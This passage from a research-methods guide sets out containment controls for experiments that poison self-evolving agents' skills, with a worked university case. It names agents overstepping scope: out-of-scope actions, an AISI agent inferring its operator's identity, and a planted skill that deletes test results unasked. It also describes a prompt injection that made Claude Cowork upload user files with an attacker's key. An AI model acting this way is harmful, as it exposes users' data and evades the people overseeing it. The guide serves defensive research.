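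Even a necessary network connection may let an agent do more than the connection's purpose requires. Anthropic let Claude Cowork contact Anthropic's own API because the product cannot work otherwise. An outside party then reported that a malicious file could supply Claude with an attacker's API key and get it to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The allowlist had checked only a request's destination, not its key. A laboratory's model gateway should therefore attach its own key and reject requests that carry any other.

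State almost always persists in experiments on self-evolving agents, because persistence is what they study. Cases should not share that state unless the experiment measures how a skill spreads between tasks.

The isolation an experiment needs depends partly on how capable the model is and whether anyone has reduced its safeguards. Public results on escape tests are a rough guide to capability. A new model with no results should count as highly capable if its predecessor was highly capable. Reduced safeguards include switched-off classifiers and training that removes refusals. A model with normal safeguards still needs containment. One study in Rashidi's survey measured harmless but out-of-scope actions at rates of up to 17.1 per cent under realistic prompts.

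Before choosing the isolation, researchers should write down the worst effect the injected skill could have, if it worked, on anything the run can reach. A skill that copies itself needs stricter isolation than one that deletes files in a disposable folder. The other controls should stay in place even when the payload is harmless, because the agent itself may act in ways nobody planned.

Researchers should not average the five answers, because a strong control in one area cannot make up for a missing one in another. If an answer is uncertain, they should start with the stricter control.

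### Minimum controls for four kinds of experiment

In the table, P marks a control based on published guidance, and I marks one inferred from attack studies, incidents and the way these agents work. Each column adds to the controls in the column on its left.

| Control | Text only | Mock tools | Executed skill code | Highly capable model with reduced safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Code execution switched off (P) | Mock services in a container (I) | MicroVM, with the skill loader inside it (P) | New minimal virtual machine for each run (P), on a host that does no other work (I) |
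| Network | Model calls only (I) | No outside access for tools (P) | No network device; packages installed beforehand (P) | A second, independent block outside the sandbox (P) |
| Memory | Private store for each case, copied from a clean snapshot (I) | Mock services reset with the store (I) | Reset also covers files, indexes and caches; no skills leave the sandbox (I) | No service that two runs can both write to (I) |
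| Credentials | Model key stays in the harness (P) | Worthless keys that only the mock services accept (I) | No working key in the sandbox (P) | A key that expires and serves one experiment (P) |
| Monitoring | Log of replies and memory writes (I) | Log of every tool call (P); alarm for an unplanned target (I) | Log kept outside the sandbox (P); automatic stop after a forbidden connection attempt (I) | Live monitor that can stop a run, and a person on call (P) |

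The compute controls for executed code follow OpenAI's plan and NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. The NVIDIA guidance recommends using a separate kernel and running skills, as well as tool calls, inside the sandbox. *Sandboxing & Isolation* advises blocking all outbound traffic for jobs that don't need it. The taxonomy's top credential score goes to proxies that keep keys out of the sandbox and to keys that expire after a session. OpenAI and AISI both include live monitoring in their responses to their incidents.

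A control marked P may not have been tested against poisoned skills. Most of this guidance addresses ordinary coding agents or capability evaluations, so applying it to attack research is a modest inference.

An experiment belongs in the mock-tools column only while nothing the agent writes can run. If its "mock" command line passes commands to a real interpreter, the experiment needs the controls for executed code. Even a highly capable model can stay in the text-only column if it has no tools or scripts, the harness treats its output only as text, and the laboratory restricts access to the results.

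### A worked case for a small university team

Suppose two doctoral students and their supervisor want to know whether poisoned trajectories make a coding agent store harmful executable skills. Like Voyager, the agent learns by writing code, trying it and saving what works. The planted skill tidies an invented software project but also deletes test results without being asked to.

The team writes 40 poisoned trajectories and 40 matching harmless ones. After the agent learns from a trajectory, the harness makes two copies of the agent and gives each one probe task in a new session. That makes 80 learning sessions and 160 probe sessions. With a limit of 15 minutes each, the 240 sessions take at most 60 hours, or 15 hours if four run at once.

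Code runs while the agent is learning, when it reuses a skill, and when the harness scores the edited project. The agent needs to reach only a hosted model, and its skills persist between sessions. The team chooses a moderately capable model with its usual safeguards, and the planted skill can delete only disposable files. The experiment therefore needs the controls for executed skill code.

| Part | Specification |
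|---|---|
| Compute | A new microVM for each session with 4 GB of memory, 20 GB of disk and at most 256 processes; skill code runs under an ordinary account in a container inside it |
| Learning software | The loader, extractor and skill bank run in the microVM, outside the container |
| Network | No network device; a local channel connects the microVM to the harness |
| Model access | A relay beside the harness adds the key, permits one model and rejects provider-run tools |
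| Packages | The team installs them in the disk image before adding any trajectories |
| Memory | The skill bank, index and caches come from a fingerprinted clean snapshot; probes use copies of the exposed agent |
| Credentials | One API key with a spending limit, used for nothing else; fake keys in the project |
| Scoring | A separate microVM checks a copy of the edited project |
| Log | The harness sends each tool call, memory write and blocked request to a second computer that accepts only new entries |

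The team needs its own log because the university's security software may not be able to monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic's business customers had this problem with Claude Cowork, where the isolation that contained Claude also blocked their monitoring tools.

Ready-made software can supply part of this setup. A guide from the University of Cambridge describes running coding agents in microVM sandboxes, which hide the host's environment variables and all its files except the project folder. Because that folder comes from the host, the team should use a disposable copy with nothing else in it. The team should also avoid the option to import existing skills, because imported skills would change the clean starting state.

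**Checks before the run.** One student writes the configuration and the other reviews it. The harness then performs the first five checks automatically and refuses to start if any of them fails:

1. A script inside the container, and then in the microVM around it, tries to reach an outside website by name, an outside IP address, the host and another university computer. Every attempt must fail, and the same script must succeed from a computer that is allowed online.
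2. A test request asks the relay for a different model, another for web search, and a third carries a different API key. The relay must reject all three.
3. The loader, the learning step and the scorer each handle a harmless skill that reports which machine is running it. None may report the host.
4. One session leaves a unique marker everywhere it can write. After the harness destroys that session, a new one must not find the marker.
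5. A simple script completes each task with the agent's own tools and permissions.
6. The students search the disk image for their names and the university's. In a test at AISI, an agent with restricted network access identified the organisation and inferred its operator's full name, partly from domain names in the network configuration.
7. They trigger a canary and confirm that both of them receive the alarm and that the stop command works.

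A session ends if it attempts a forbidden connection, changes anything outside the project folder and its own skill store, or reaches 15 minutes. It also ends if the log records nothing for a minute or the agent asks to stop. All sessions stop if any one of them touches a canary, finds material from another run, or gains administrator rights. They also stop after three crashes in a row, or if nobody acknowledges an alarm within ten minutes.

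The harness enforces these rules without asking a student to approve each command. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93 per cent of permission requests, and a student facing thousands of similar commands would probably approve them at a similar rate. After any general stop, a colleague from another research group reads the explanation and decides whether work can resume.

At the end of an ordinary session, the harness waits for background extraction to finish and copies out the replies, scores and write log as plain data. It keeps an exposed agent only until that agent's two probes are complete, then destroys the microVM and its storage. After an emergency stop, it suspends the microVM, cancels waiting jobs and saves a copy of the memory before anyone cleans up.

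After the last session, the team revokes the API key and destroys the remaining skill banks. It moves the poisoned trajectories to an encrypted archive and keeps the logs in restricted storage for a stated period, such as two years. In their group chat, the students refer to trajectories by number instead of pasting them. Anthropic's staff once shared a working malicious prompt on Slack before someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack.

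### What a small team can and cannot leave out

Many of the controls in this specification require little more than time to configure, though a team without a security engineer or spare machines may find the full set excessive. UT Austin course slides show a single container command that turns off the network, makes the container's own files read-only, removes special privileges, and limits memory to 1 GB and processes to 128. The software is free. A private skill bank for each case mainly uses disk space, and a separate API key takes minutes to create.

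Virtual machines require more work than containers. Anthropic's documentation for running its agents rates the performance overhead of virtual machines as high and their protection as excellent with correct setup. It rates the overhead of containers as low and their protection as "setup dependent". The delay from virtual machines matters less in an experiment of this size than the rating suggests, because starting 240 microVMs at Firecracker's reported speed adds about half a minute in total, not counting the time to load the agent's software. Learning to configure them is the larger burden, which a ready-made product can reduce.

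If the team's computers cannot run microVMs, it can rent sandboxes. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Sandboxes* runs each test case with a cloud provider while Inspect stays on the researcher's computer. This moves hostile code from the university's machines to the provider's, so the team has to confirm that the provider permits attack research and can block outbound traffic. It also has to check that each sandbox has its own kernel, because the package supports Daytona, the container product in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's comparison.

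Some controls are expensive mainly because they need people or extra equipment. A team can do without them if it asks a narrower question:

| Control | What the team gives up to do without it |
|---|---|
| Separate kernel | Running skill code; the study can show that a harmful skill forms, but not what happens when it runs |
| Realistic mock services | Tasks that involve email, payments or websites |
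| Live monitor and a person on call | Highly capable models with reduced safeguards |
| Dedicated host | The same models, or any payload that could crash a shared machine |

Narrowing the question can also change which agent the team studies. The agent in the worked case tries its code before saving it, so even a study of whether harmful skills form would run that code. To remove the virtual machine, the team would have to switch to an agent that saves untested drafts. That agent's skill bank might then include harmful drafts that would have failed the original agent's trial, so the measured rate would apply only to agents that skip the trial.

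The table has no entry for private memory because removing it saves almost nothing and can spoil the result of even a text-only study. It also has no entry for the closed network, because a team that lacks the resources to replace an outside service with a mock should drop the task that needs the service rather than open the network.
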